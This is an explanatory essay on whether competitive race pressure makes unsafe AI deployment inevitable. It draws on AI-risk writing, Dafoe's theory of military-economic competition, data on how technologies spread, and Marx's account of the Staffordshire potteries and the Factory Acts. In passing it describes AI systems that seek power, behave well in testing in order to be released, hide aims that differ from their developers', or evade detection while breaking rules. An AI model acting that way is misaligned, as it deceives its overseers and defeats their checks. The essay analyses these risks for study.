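# Competitive race pressure and economic determinism in arguments about AI risk

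## What do arguments about an AI race claim?

An AI race is a contest in which companies or states hurry to build or deploy more capable artificial intelligence because each fears that a rival will get there first. The main corporate competitors are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. The most often named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The main state competitors are the United States and China. Writers who warn about such a race mostly fear that a competitor afraid of falling behind will release systems without proper testing, or hand decisions to AI that nobody can supervise. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, includes this danger in its definition of an AI arms race, in which two or more competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI "with inadequate oversight and control".

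Many of the people who build these systems share the fear. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). In the full text, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Axios' *AI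 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

In arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, competition is meant to explain why anyone would use unsafe AI systems. Even if AI systems turn out to be very hard to make safe, it doesn't follow that people will use unsafe ones. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the point with aeroplanes. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Careless companies also lose money when their products fail. By the estimate Carlsmith cites, the crashes of Boeing's 737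 MAX cost about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. A developer whose AI system escapes control might also be among the victims.

Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why people would deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith considers several explanations. The developers may not know that the system is dangerous, perhaps because it behaved well in testing in order to be released. Or it may be so useful that they accept the risk. A further explanation is the *race premise*, the claim that competition will lead people to deploy unsafe or highly autonomous AI even if most of those involved would prefer not to.

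These arguments use terms from economics, which food delivery can illustrate. Several companies deliver meals in the same town, and customers order from whichever arrives soonest. One company lets its couriers ride on the pavement and through red lights, which saves five minutes a trip. Much of the added danger falls on pedestrians, who neither ordered the meal nor earn anything from it. This is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than the one who acts. The other companies start losing orders, so they let their couriers do the same. The first company, having lost its lead, then stops checking brakes. Competition in which each rival lowers its safety standards because the others do is a *race to the bottom*. In the end no company is faster than the rest, so none has gained orders, and all of them have injured couriers and angry neighbours. Every company would be better off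 if they all rode carefully, but any company that did so alone would lose orders. Economists call this a *collective action problem*.

An externality can exist without a collective action problem. If only pedestrians got hurt, the delivery companies would have no particular reason to want a truce. They are stuck, rather than merely selfish, because the recklessness harms them too. The race premise is about people who are stuck in this way. It also leaves little room for good character, since a conscientious manager put in charge of one company would have to let the couriers ride as before or lose its customers. *Economic determinism* generalizes this idea, holding that competition between states as well as firms fixes outcomes whatever individuals prefer. It differs from *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, with little room for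 human choice.

### The argument in five steps

Authors word the argument differently and often leave parts of it unstated. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Faster or more autonomous AI gives whoever uses it a competitive advantage.
2. Safety costs time or performance.
3. Part of the harm from unsafe AI falls on people other than those who deploy it.
4. Competitors who hold back lose ground, or bolder ones replace them.
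5. No agreement or law changes this in time.

Therefore competitors deploy unsafe AI, whatever the individuals among them prefer.

The advantage in step 1 comes from delegating work to AI as much as from speed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and the use of resources, so that a company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that doesn't. A firm can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues similarly that a modern armed force without AI would be no match for one that had it.

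Carlsmith illustrates how hard it would be to refuse such an advantage with a thought experiment. Scientists engineer chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they produce vaccine designs, clean energy prototypes and winning political strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees would also seize power in some circumstances. Carlsmith thinks some people would use them anyway, and those who refused would lose their senate races and fall behind their business and military competitors.

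Step 2 covers two ways that safety can put a developer at a disadvantage. First, time and effort that go into making a system safe don't go into making it more capable. Carlsmith's account of an AI race starts from this trade-off. Second, safety can make the finished product less effective. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) compares an AI agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has more options, and it does better when an undetected offence would help it.

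Step 3 is usually compared to climate change. People who emit carbon do not bear most of the damage, and Carlsmith suggests that something similar could hold for a developer who gambles on a possibly dangerous system for profit or power. Carlsmith also points out that the comparison is imperfect, because the emitter usually suffers little and late, whereas an AI developer could die of its own mistake, perhaps at once. The externality still persists when the probabilities are small. One deployment may add very little to the total danger, so whoever decides on it can disregard the risk, but the risks of many deployments by many developers add up. As a hypothetical example, if each of 500 deployments carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39 per cent.

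In step 4, cautious competitors may give in. Carlsmith describes a loop in which a developer that would have spent longer on safety if its position were secure takes more risk to keep that position. Its rivals respond by taking more risk, and the first developer then takes still more, until each has either accepted the prevailing level of risk or dropped out. Alternatively, cautious developers may keep their standards and lose influence. Among many competitors, some will probably be overconfident or care less about harm to strangers. If they spend less on safety, their systems may improve faster, and the least careful developers end up owning the most powerful AI even though no one has changed their mind. Writers who compare competition with evolution would attribute this to *selection pressure*, meaning whatever makes some variants (products, firms, AI systems) spread more than others.

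Steps 1 to 4 describe a pressure to race, but predicting that the race will continue also requires step 5, since a few traffic police could end the couriers' race within a week. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that regulators will do the equivalent with AI. Deployment may move faster than regulators can. Employers must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for human workers, but they face few comparable costs when they use AI instead. Companies that grow rich on AI can also spend money on influencing the states that would have to restrain them. "Pacing the Frontier" accepts step 5 only as a description of the present. The letter says that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown *today*, and it aims to get those tools built so that step 5 is no longer true.

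Authors also disagree about what competition leads to. Carlsmith worries about AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people lose their influence even if no system misbehaves, because economies and states stop needing human labour and judgement. Engineers could therefore solve the first problem without solving the second. Kulveit and colleagues make this point when they write that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be sufficient.

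### How strong is the conclusion?

The same five steps support conclusions of very different strength, depending on how one reads "lose ground" and "in time". On a weak reading, competition tempts people to cut safety, but they may resist. On a stronger reading, it makes unsafe deployment likely because enough people will usually give way. On the strongest reading, it makes unsafe deployment unavoidable, and no choice that anyone could realistically make would prevent it. Only the strongest reading is economic determinism in the full sense.

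The readings also differ in what evidence would count against them. Many historical cases of rivals holding back would be compatible with the claim that competition tempts rivals to go ahead. Those cases would be evidence against the claim that rivals will probably give in to the temptation, to the extent that they resemble AI. Even a single case of rivals permanently holding back from something that offered a large and immediate advantage would be a serious problem for the claim that competition always wins.

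Carlsmith's section on externalities and competition makes one of the weaker claims, and is almost entirely about what could happen. A developer "could be incentivized, in a more competitive context, to accept increased risk", but Carlsmith calls the actual effect of competition on a given AI technology "a substantially further question". Pharmaceutical companies also compete and gain from being first, yet Carlsmith sees no race to the bottom on safety among them, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised the minimum level of safety. Later in the chapter, Carlsmith is somewhat more pessimistic. As AI systems prove useful in tests, it will be "increasingly difficult to resist deploying them", especially under competition, and Carlsmith expects at least some of the most attractive systems to be liable to seek power. This amounts to a claim about what is likely,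 with competition as one of several causes. Carlsmith's overall estimate in the report of the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 was about 5 per cent, raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. The estimate combines six premises, so it does not show how strong the race premise is.

Amodei, who runs one of the competing companies, recently made a claim that is about as mild. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he wrote that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives "can make these risks more acute". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it. This view is close to the opposite of determinism, though it is also a defence of his own role in building AI.

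Hendrycks is harder to place because the wording shifts. Hendrycks writes that companies and countries that resist handing work to AI "will simply be outcompeted", but this line comes from a story about the future that Hendrycks labels hypothetical and far from certain, and it depends on AI being highly skilled at the work. In the main argument, Hendrycks writes that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development" and that competition "may keep lowering safety standards". Hendrycks also allows that global and economic coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition that selection depends on. "Likely" seems the fair reading, though some sentences go further.

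*Gradual Disempowerment* also makes a stronger claim in its summary than in its chapter on the economy. The summary says without qualification that people who resist the pressure to replace humans "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". In the chapter, companies that keep strict human oversight "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage". Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals for slowing the process, although they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, replacing human managers with AI soon "seems inevitable" because refusing would bring immediate economic disadvantage, but the sentence is in a passage on how a loss of control *can* occur. Quoted alone, such lines suggest more certainty than the papers express.

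The strongest unhedged claim of inevitability comes from people who welcome the outcome. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay on the website of the company Mechanize, argues that hard physical constraints and "unavoidable economic incentives" have to a first approximation already settled the course of civilisation. It says AI agents that fully replace human workers "will inevitably be created" because they will be far more competitive than tools that merely assist people, and that anyone who declines to build them only leaves the job to others. The essay concedes that societies may manage to delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but holds that they cannot forgo it. It expects full automation to be very good for people and does not argue that the automated systems will be unsafe, so the most determinist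 of these texts supports only part of what the race premise requires.

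## Is the claim about technology or about incentives?

The Mechanize essay attributes the future it describes to physical constraints and economic incentives, and treats the two as one cause. They lead to different kinds of determinism. People can't change a course set by technology itself, but a course set by competition is fixed only as long as they keep competing on the same terms, and a treaty or a law might change those terms.

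Technological determinism combines the claim that technology develops by its own logic with the claim that technology shapes society. A person can accept either claim without the other. For example, someone might think the computer was bound to be invented but that each country decides for itself how to use it.

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, defended a moderate version of both claims. Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner, an economist, thought the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill. He pointed out that separate inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that most advances are small. Nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700, for example. To build a machine, a society needs the knowledge and also the right skills and industries.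 Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in antiquity, but it was a toy. Even Watt and Boulton had trouble making a piston fit its cylinder, and steam power could not spread until metalworking improved.

Heilbroner was more cautious about technology's effects on society. A steam-powered factory needs workers to come to one place at fixed hours, while a craftsman can work at home on his own schedule. But the Soviet Union called itself socialist and had much the same factories as the capitalist countries, so Heilbroner suggested that the steam-mill leads to the industrial manager, not necessarily the capitalist. He called this position "soft determinism", after William James. He also limited the fixed sequence to societies that wanted to develop productive technology, so it does not cover the many societies that have adopted technologies they did not want.

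### Competition as the mechanism

Allan Dafoe argues that competition pushes societies to adopt technology. Dafoe, a political scientist, developed the theory as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He restated it in a February 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Critics of determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

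The theory of *military-economic adaptationism* applies under three conditions. Groups must compete intensely, militarily or economically, for a prolonged period. Technology must make new arrangements possible, such as a different way of running an army, a factory or a whole society. And some of those arrangements must give the groups that adopt them an advantage over groups that don't.

When all three conditions hold, a group that dislikes an advantageous arrangement must either adopt it anyway or lose resources to the groups that have. Over time, the surviving groups come to resemble one another in whatever matters for competing, though they may still differ in other ways, such as religion or music. What each group would have preferred makes little difference in the long run. People still make every decision, so the argument doesn't require technology to have a will of its own. If any condition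 fails, the prediction fails too. A group without serious rivals can ignore a useful weapon for a long time, and competition won't force anyone to adopt a technology that confers no advantage.

Groups often adapt before anybody has beaten them. Dafoe calls this *vicarious selection* and illustrates it with aircraft design. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than building one aeroplane after another and waiting to see which ones crash. Governments and companies similarly imagine what a rival could do to them and change course in advance. This explains how competition could shape a country that has not fought a war for generations.

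It also makes the theory harder to test. If a government modernises its army in peacetime, Dafoe can say that it anticipated a threat, while a critic can say that its leaders admired military greatness. Dafoe acknowledges the problem. If both defeats and the avoidance of defeats count as evidence for the theory, testing it requires an independent measure of how strong the competition was.

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject determinist explanations. These social constructivists study how particular people came to design and adopt particular machines, and they find arguments, dead ends and choices where a determinist would expect necessity. Dafoe thinks they are often right about the details but wrong to dismiss the larger pattern. He compares them to scientists who explain waves by studying wind and thrown stones, and who laugh at a colleague for noticing that the water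 also rises and falls with the Moon. The colleague would be right about the tides even before anyone could explain them. Competition is meant to explain the larger pattern in technology, as gravity explains the tides.

### Britain's power stations and Japan's guns

One of Dafoe's examples comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity. British towns at first had their own power stations and supply systems. Hughes argued that this suited British ideas of democracy, because it left electricity under local control. It was also expensive. The First World War greatly increased the demand for power, and the cost of running so many small, unconnected systems became hard to justify. Parliament created a board to build a national grid in 1926. (Dafoe dated the change to the Second World War in the interview, but the grid was already running by then.)

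The British had therefore kept an arrangement they liked for as long as they could. This fits the theory, though not perfectly. Eight years passed between the end of the war and the Act, long enough for ordinary concerns about the price of electricity to have influenced it. Competition also didn't determine who would own or run the grid.

Japan is Dafoe's main case. The Tokugawa shoguns came to power in the early seventeenth century, after a long period of civil war, and inherited a country with many firearms. They restored a social order with the samurai at the top, brought the gunmakers together under central control and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says Japan eventually lost the technology. This is probably an exaggeration, since villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops, but Japan did stop keeping up with foreign weapons for about two hundred years.

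In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind without sails. He demonstrated their cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. The new government sent people abroad to study Western industry, and within several decades Japan could fight the Western powers for control of Asia. In Dafoe's account, Japan had been free to do without modern weapons only as long as the West allowed it.

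Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that Japan was also an island. A country on the Asian steppe would have had to worry about invasion much sooner. The sea weakened the competition for two centuries, until steamships made it easier to cross.

Dafoe chose the Japanese case because it is unusually clean, so it illustrates the theory better than it tests it. Japan's restraint lasted two hundred years before it ended, so people can cite it both for and against the view that competition always wins. The race premise is usually about the next few years or decades. A theory that is right about the long run could still be of little help in predicting whether AI developers will wait another five years before they deploy something.

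### Where the theory is weakest

Dafoe treats military competition between groups without shared institutions as the most deterministic, and competition in well-regulated markets as the least. No police force protects a country from invasion, and a country that loses a war may cease to exist. A company in a regulated market can go bankrupt, but its staff usually find other jobs, and the state can change what it takes to win. If a government bans lead in paint, no manufacturer loses customers to a rival that still uses it. On this view, the race premise should be most plausible for rival armies and least plausible for companies under one effective regulator, with AI companies in different countries somewhere in between. Dafoe also thinks that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although appeals to national security still strongly influence domestic politics.

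Another limit, which matters at least as much for AI, is that the theory predicts groups will adopt what helps them compete, but whether unsafe AI helps them compete is a separate question. Dafoe notes that AI assistants are bad products unless they are reasonably safe and do what users want. Researchers worried about AI safety developed a key method for achieving this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Dafoe suggests that without them the market might have demanded something similar perhaps two years later. He is more worried about problems that today's products give companies little reason to solve, such as a future system that hides the fact that its aims differ from its developer's, and the race premise depends on cases of this kind.

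### What two centuries of data add

Showing how strong the pressure usually is takes more than a few memorable cases. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied the spread of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They asked why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. They argue that governments usually protect industries that a new technology would hurt, but become less willing to do so when they fear other states.

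Their model makes the trade-off explicit. A government chooses how much to support a technology, a number *s* between 0 and 1. Established firms offer it money or votes to block the technology, and consumers offer the same to promote it. With some probability *p*, the country then gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength could fall anywhere in a range whose width depends on *γ*. When *γ* is small, states are closely matched and disputes are harder to avoid. Milner and Solstad measure the competitiveness of the system as *τ* = *p*/*γ*. The government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

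3*V*(*s*, *τ*) + *g<sub>f</sub>*(*s*) + *g<sub>c</sub>*(*s*),

where *V* is the expected result of international disputes and the other two terms are what firms and consumers gain or lose from the technology itself. *V* counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers would all suffer if the country lost. As *τ* rises, *V* matters more and support for the technology goes up. But as long as both lobbies are still contributing, *s* never reaches 1. Even in a model built to show the power of competition, domestic politics keeps some influence.

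Milner and Solstad measured competition with an index of how far power is concentrated in a few states, based on each state's share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. States adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly. A fall of one standard deviation from average concentration went with a rise in the yearly growth of technology use per person from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

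That ordering in time does not prove cause and effect, as Milner and Solstad acknowledge. Measures of national power also partly measure technology, since they include steel and energy, although the result held when those two were left out. This is decent evidence that competition between states speeds up adoption by a sizeable amount, but it does not show that competition leaves governments no choice, because countries were adopting technology at a fair pace anyway. The study did not measure safety. It lists prohibitive safety standards among the ways governments hold a technology back, so frightened governments would probably relax some of them, but that is an inference.

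Evidence from earlier periods is harder to interpret. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) traced military technology through almost 10,000 years of pre-industrial history, using records of 373 societies in 35 regions. World population, a region's closeness to the main Eurasian trade routes, iron-working and horse riding were all strong predictors of how military technology changed. An individual state's population, territory and sophistication of government played no major role. This seems to count against the idea that each society chose its own path. But Turchin and colleagues did not measure how intense the competition was. They describe the pressure on neighbouring societies to copy a successful weapon, but their results would also make sense if larger, better connected populations simply had more inventors and more ideas to build on. The finding that iron-working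 and horse riding were predictors fits Heilbroner's ordered sequence about as well as it fits Dafoe's account.

### Changing one and holding the other fixed

One way to separate the two determinisms is to keep the technology the same, change the incentives and see whether people behave differently.

Sweden came close to a natural experiment on this question, because its railway policy changed between 1852 and 1854 when the technology was much the same but the country felt less safe. Milner and Solstad describe how its parliament debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century, and how private attempts to raise the money failed in the 1840s. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and within months Swedish politicians were comparing railways to fortifications. Reports on moving troops by rail had already been circulating in neighbouring Denmark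 for about two decades. The state soon began to build, and by the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on railways.

Japan's early experience with guns also suggests that incentives matter more than the technology itself. Japanese armies used firearms heavily while they were fighting one another, and the shoguns could set them aside once the fighting had ended. The later period is less useful as a test because the foreign threat and the steamship arrived together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of incentives from that of technology.

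In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build nuclear power stations. They attribute the difference to incentives, since a reactor accident mostly harms the country that built the reactor. This is a looser comparison, because reactors and bombs are different machines and so the technology is not really constant.

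The reverse test holds the incentives fixed and changes the technology. Milner and Solstad did something like this when they dropped televisions and cash machines from their twenty technologies, reasoning that neither helps much against a foreign threat. The states, years and rivalries stayed the same, but the link between competition and adoption grew about 20 per cent stronger. Competition apparently pushed countries towards trucks, railways and power stations more than towards televisions and cash machines.

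Both tests therefore find an effect. What a technology can do determines which choices bring an advantage, and the strength of the competition determines how much an actor loses by choosing something else. The race premise depends on both, but it does not require technology to have a logic of its own. In the food delivery example, bicycles made it possible for couriers to use the pavement, but competition between the companies pushed them to do it.

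### What rejecting technological determinism leaves unanswered

Narayanan and Kapoor are among the best-known critics of the idea that AI will transform society by itself. A later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, calls the rejection of technological determinism "one of the core premises" of their essay. They argue that the social effects of a powerful technology come from complicated interactions between the technology and people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. For example, most observers failed to predict that flattering chatbots would harm some users, while the widely expected manipulation of elections by AI did not happen. They also argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives companies, institutions and governments many opportunities to intervene.

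All of this is compatible with the race premise. A company may have a dozen opportunities to make its product safer and pass up every one because each would lose it customers. Its managers would agree that they had a choice, but would say that the safer option was too expensive to take alone.

In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of races with arguments about incentives. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using in business, and they expect regulation to make companies pay for harm that the market does not deter. They see no straightforward reason for countries to race to deploy civilian AI, because a country that regulates carelessly mostly hurts itself. These replies address the right argument and may be correct, but they depend on who bears the losses from accidents and how soon regulators act. Objecting to technological determinism does not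 settle either question.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that if a person had to approve every action an AI system took, the arrangement would usually become a rubber stamp or be "outcompeted by a less safe solution". Kulveit and colleagues predict something similar for companies that insist on strict human oversight. But Narayanan and Kapoor think audits, continuous monitoring and automatic shut-offs can keep people in control at a lower cost. In the newsletter, they add that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that gains from AI feed arms races that bring society little benefit. Their essay leaves out military AI on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and dynamics of its own, though if Dafoe is right, competition leaves the least room for choice there.

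### How technology shapes the incentives

The race premise is about both incentives and technology, because some of the strongest incentives to race arise from the properties of AI itself.

Returns to scale are one example. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each extra customer costs very little. A company with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to pay for training, and a company with 10 million needs $100. Losing customers therefore makes it harder to win them back, so a developer has more to fear from a delay than a hairdresser does.

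The advantage of moving first also depends on the technology. If an AI system can do much of the research needed to build its successor, a small lead may grow, and a company that spends six months on extra testing could lose its position for good. If rivals can catch up within weeks, the leader gains much less by rushing. Easy copying can increase or reduce the pressure to race. Cheap copies make it attractive to replace staff with AI, but if rivals can easily imitate a system, its developer's lead will be short. They could imitate a good safety method just as easily.

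Technology can also affect the number of competitors. Dafoe argues that some central ideas behind today's neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was likely to make the breakthrough fairly soon even if a particular laboratory held back. This is close to Heilbroner's ordered sequence, and it makes restraint by a few companies less effective.

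People can also change the technology that creates the incentives. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car instead of decades after it. A method that made AI safer without reducing speed or performance would remove the trade-off that the race premise relies on, and competitors would have no reason to refuse it. Dafoe supports looking for such methods but warns that steering technology this way is hard. Anyone who could predict which step would work next could already build a business on it, and predicting where that step would lead is even harder.

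## What can be learned from Marxist and other structural theories of competition?

A structural theory explains people's actions more by the position they occupy, such as mill owner or head of state, than by their character. The race premise is structural because it predicts that careful and reckless developers will end up acting much alike. Marx made the same kind of prediction about Victorian employers, who left unusually good records of what they wanted to do and their reasons for not doing it.

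### Marx and the Staffordshire potters

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx describes employers who worked adults and children for so long that it ruined their health. He thought that workers produced the value of their wages in only part of the day and that the employer kept what they produced in the rest, so each extra hour at the same wage meant more profit. But he wrote that, taken as a whole, the long hours did not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because free competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on each capitalist as "external coercive laws". In a later chapter he uses the more familiar phrase "coercive laws of competition".

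In Marx's account, competition enforces the pursuit of profit but doesn't create it. An owner who would settle for less profit still has to pursue it as hard as other owners do, because a rival with a longer working day can sell more cheaply. But Marx never claimed that competition alone determines how long people work. He writes that capital is reckless of workers' health "unless under compulsion from society".

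In a footnote, Marx cites as evidence a petition in which twenty-six firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked the government for a law on child labour. The firms deplored the evils of child labour but wrote that they could not prevent them "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". Marx explains that competition with other capitalists kept the firms from voluntarily limiting children's hours.

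Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, supports part of this. In 1864 a minister, Henry Bruce, introduced a bill to regulate the potteries and several other trades. He told the Commons that the potteries employed about 4,500 children between eight and twelve and 6,500 young people between thirteen and eighteen. Even under the best masters, the youngest generally worked eleven or twelve hours a day. Some carried moulded clay into stoves where the temperature was often between 120 and 130 degrees Fahrenheit.

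Bruce also paraphrased the petition, and his version contains a reason that is missing from Marx's quotation. The manufacturers could not rely on an agreement because only some of them would have consented to it. This may have been a problem of competition, since firms that signed could have lost orders to firms that didn't. But perhaps some employers simply saw nothing wrong with child labour, and an agreement would have done nothing for the children who worked for them. In the words that Marx and Bruce report, the potters do not mention competition. (Marx dates the petition to early 1863, but it may be older. Bruce said the potters had asked for a commission of inquiry, and Hansard shows that the commission's first report had already reached the Home Secretary by June of that year.)

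The manufacturers had other obstacles besides their rivals. Workmen, rather than the firm, often employed the boys. Some of these men took the first days of the week off and then worked very long days to catch up, and the boys had to keep pace for no extra pay. The commissioners found that manufacturers disliked the custom but feared that stopping it would cause unrest and delay orders. Many workmen petitioned against the bill. The manufacturers wanted a law, but the members of Parliament who spoke for them wanted it to keep all children under ten out of the potteries, whereas the bill allowed children to work half-time from the age of eight. Bruce thought this was perhaps the first time that employers had started a campaign of this kind themselves. AI companies have since done so too.

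Other cases in the book fit the theory better. The Cooksleys of Bristol, who made nails and chains, adopted the factory rules voluntarily. Neighbouring firms then enticed their boys to work elsewhere after six in the evening, and the Cooksleys complained that the boys were using up their strength for someone else. A London box-maker named Simpson said he would sign any petition for a law, because after closing for the night he worried that others were working later and taking his orders. In Blackburn, cotton manufacturers agreed on shorter hours for a fixed period ending in November 1871. The wealthier ones used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised to help fund the campaign.

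### What the Factory Acts changed

Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and employers ignored them. The Factory Act of 1833 set a limit in textile mills of eight hours a day for children between nine and thirteen, and twelve hours for young people up to eighteen. Many owners evaded it by splitting up each child's hours in ways that inspectors could not follow. Some owners who had obeyed the Act then complained to Parliament about competition from those who broke it. In 1844 Parliament extended the twelve-hour limit to women.

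The potteries came under the Factory Acts in 1864. Their owners had protested that the nature of the work made regular hours impossible. Marx reports that every "impossibility" had vanished within sixteen months. The potteries began preparing their liquid clay by pressure instead of evaporation and built new drying stoves that used much less fuel, and costs did not rise. Exports in 1865 were £138,628 above the average for the previous three years, though this is weak evidence because the American Civil War had disrupted trade in those years. The Act also made employers clean more than 200 workshops, some of which had not been cleaned for at least twenty years.

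These improvements are hard to reconcile with the view that competition forces firms to adopt whatever methods are profitable. If the new methods saved money, competition should already have made the potters use them. Yet according to a report that Marx quotes, the previous century had seen no comparable advances. The firms had apparently competed for decades while overlooking a better way to work, and part of the cost they expected from shorter hours did not exist.

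After 1864 the potters still competed for orders, but the law no longer let them do so by making small children work fourteen-hour days. Larger firms found it easier to comply than small ones, which often could not afford the new equipment. Marx saw limits to what such laws could do. Doctors agreed that each worker needed at least 500 cubic feet of air, but Marx thought Parliament would never require this much, because doing so would immediately ruin thousands of small employers. He also observed that when the law restrained capital at one point, capitalists made up for it more recklessly elsewhere.

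The laws came about partly because employers asked for them, but also through a long struggle by workers, which Marx describes. The workers sometimes benefited from quarrels among their superiors. In the 1840s manufacturers promised to support a ten-hour day because they needed workers' help to repeal the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high. The landowning Tories, who stood to lose from repeal, retaliated by denouncing conditions in the mills.

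### Cohen and Brenner on where the pressure comes from

Marx distinguished the *forces of production*, such as tools, skills and knowledge, from the *relations of production*, such as serfdom and wage labour, which determine who controls those forces. In a well-known 1859 preface, he suggested that the forces shape the relations. In *Rationality and Class Struggle*, Levine and Wright find "a rigidly determinist cast" in the preface that fits poorly with most later Western Marxism.

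The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx's theory in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), arguing that the productive forces tend to grow throughout history because people face scarcity and are clever enough to find ways to reduce it. Property relations last while they help these forces grow and give way when they hold them back. On this reading, capitalism won because it was good at developing industry, partly through competition.

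The historian Robert Brenner thought this was backwards. In a 1976 article on agriculture in pre-industrial Europe, he compared regions that had faced similar changes in population and trade but developed very differently. Many English farmers rented their land on commercial leases, so they had to farm about as cheaply as their neighbours or lose it. French peasants had more secure rights to their land, so they could feed their families first and sell what was left, and nobody evicted them for being inefficient. In much of eastern Europe, lords tightened serfdom and took more labour from peasants instead of improving the farms. Brenner argued that people face constant pressure to cut costs only when they depend on the market for their living, and that property relations determine whether they do.

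The two readings suggest different answers about whether restraint can last. If Cohen is right, a society that shields people from competition will sooner or later come under strain, because it holds back production. In Brenner's account, peasants escaped competitive pressure for centuries. Historians such as Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie objected that Brenner gave population too small a role. Brenner's theory also explains how the pressure began in England better than it explains why so much of the world followed.

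### Elster's demand for a mechanism

Cohen's theory explains property relations by their good effects on production. It says that the relations arise or survive because, in those circumstances, they *would* help production. Cohen argued that this tendency exists beforehand, so the theory does not explain the relations by something that happens after them. Biologists explain in the same way when they say that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly.

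The social theorist Jon Elster objected that biologists can explain a trait by its effects because they have natural selection. Birds with lighter bones, for example, left more descendants. Marxists usually had no equivalent, so they could not tell whether an institution existed because it was useful to capitalists or merely happened to be. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) and other writings, Elster urged them to explain history through the choices of individuals and to use game theory when those choices affect one another. Cohen replied that people can have good evidence that something exists because of its effects before they know how, as naturalists did before Darwin. This is true, but the evidence must be strong enough to rule out coincidence.

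Levine, Sober and Wright, in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, accept Elster's demand that theories of society explain how large patterns come about through what people do. They reject the further claim that facts about individuals are all there is to explain.

Alan Carling proposed a mechanism for Cohen's theory. Class struggle produces new economic systems, somewhat as mutation produces new traits, and competition between the systems decides which survive. Carling considers Cohen's own argument, which relies on people's intentions, untenable, but thinks that this competitive version "may even be true". It is compatible with both Brenner's account of how capitalism began and Cohen's account of why it spread, and it is close to Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition. Elster's objection applies to the race premise as well. Anyone who claims that unsafe AI will spread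 because it is useful to competitors also has to say what would happen to a company that refused to use it, for example that customers would leave or investors would replace its managers.

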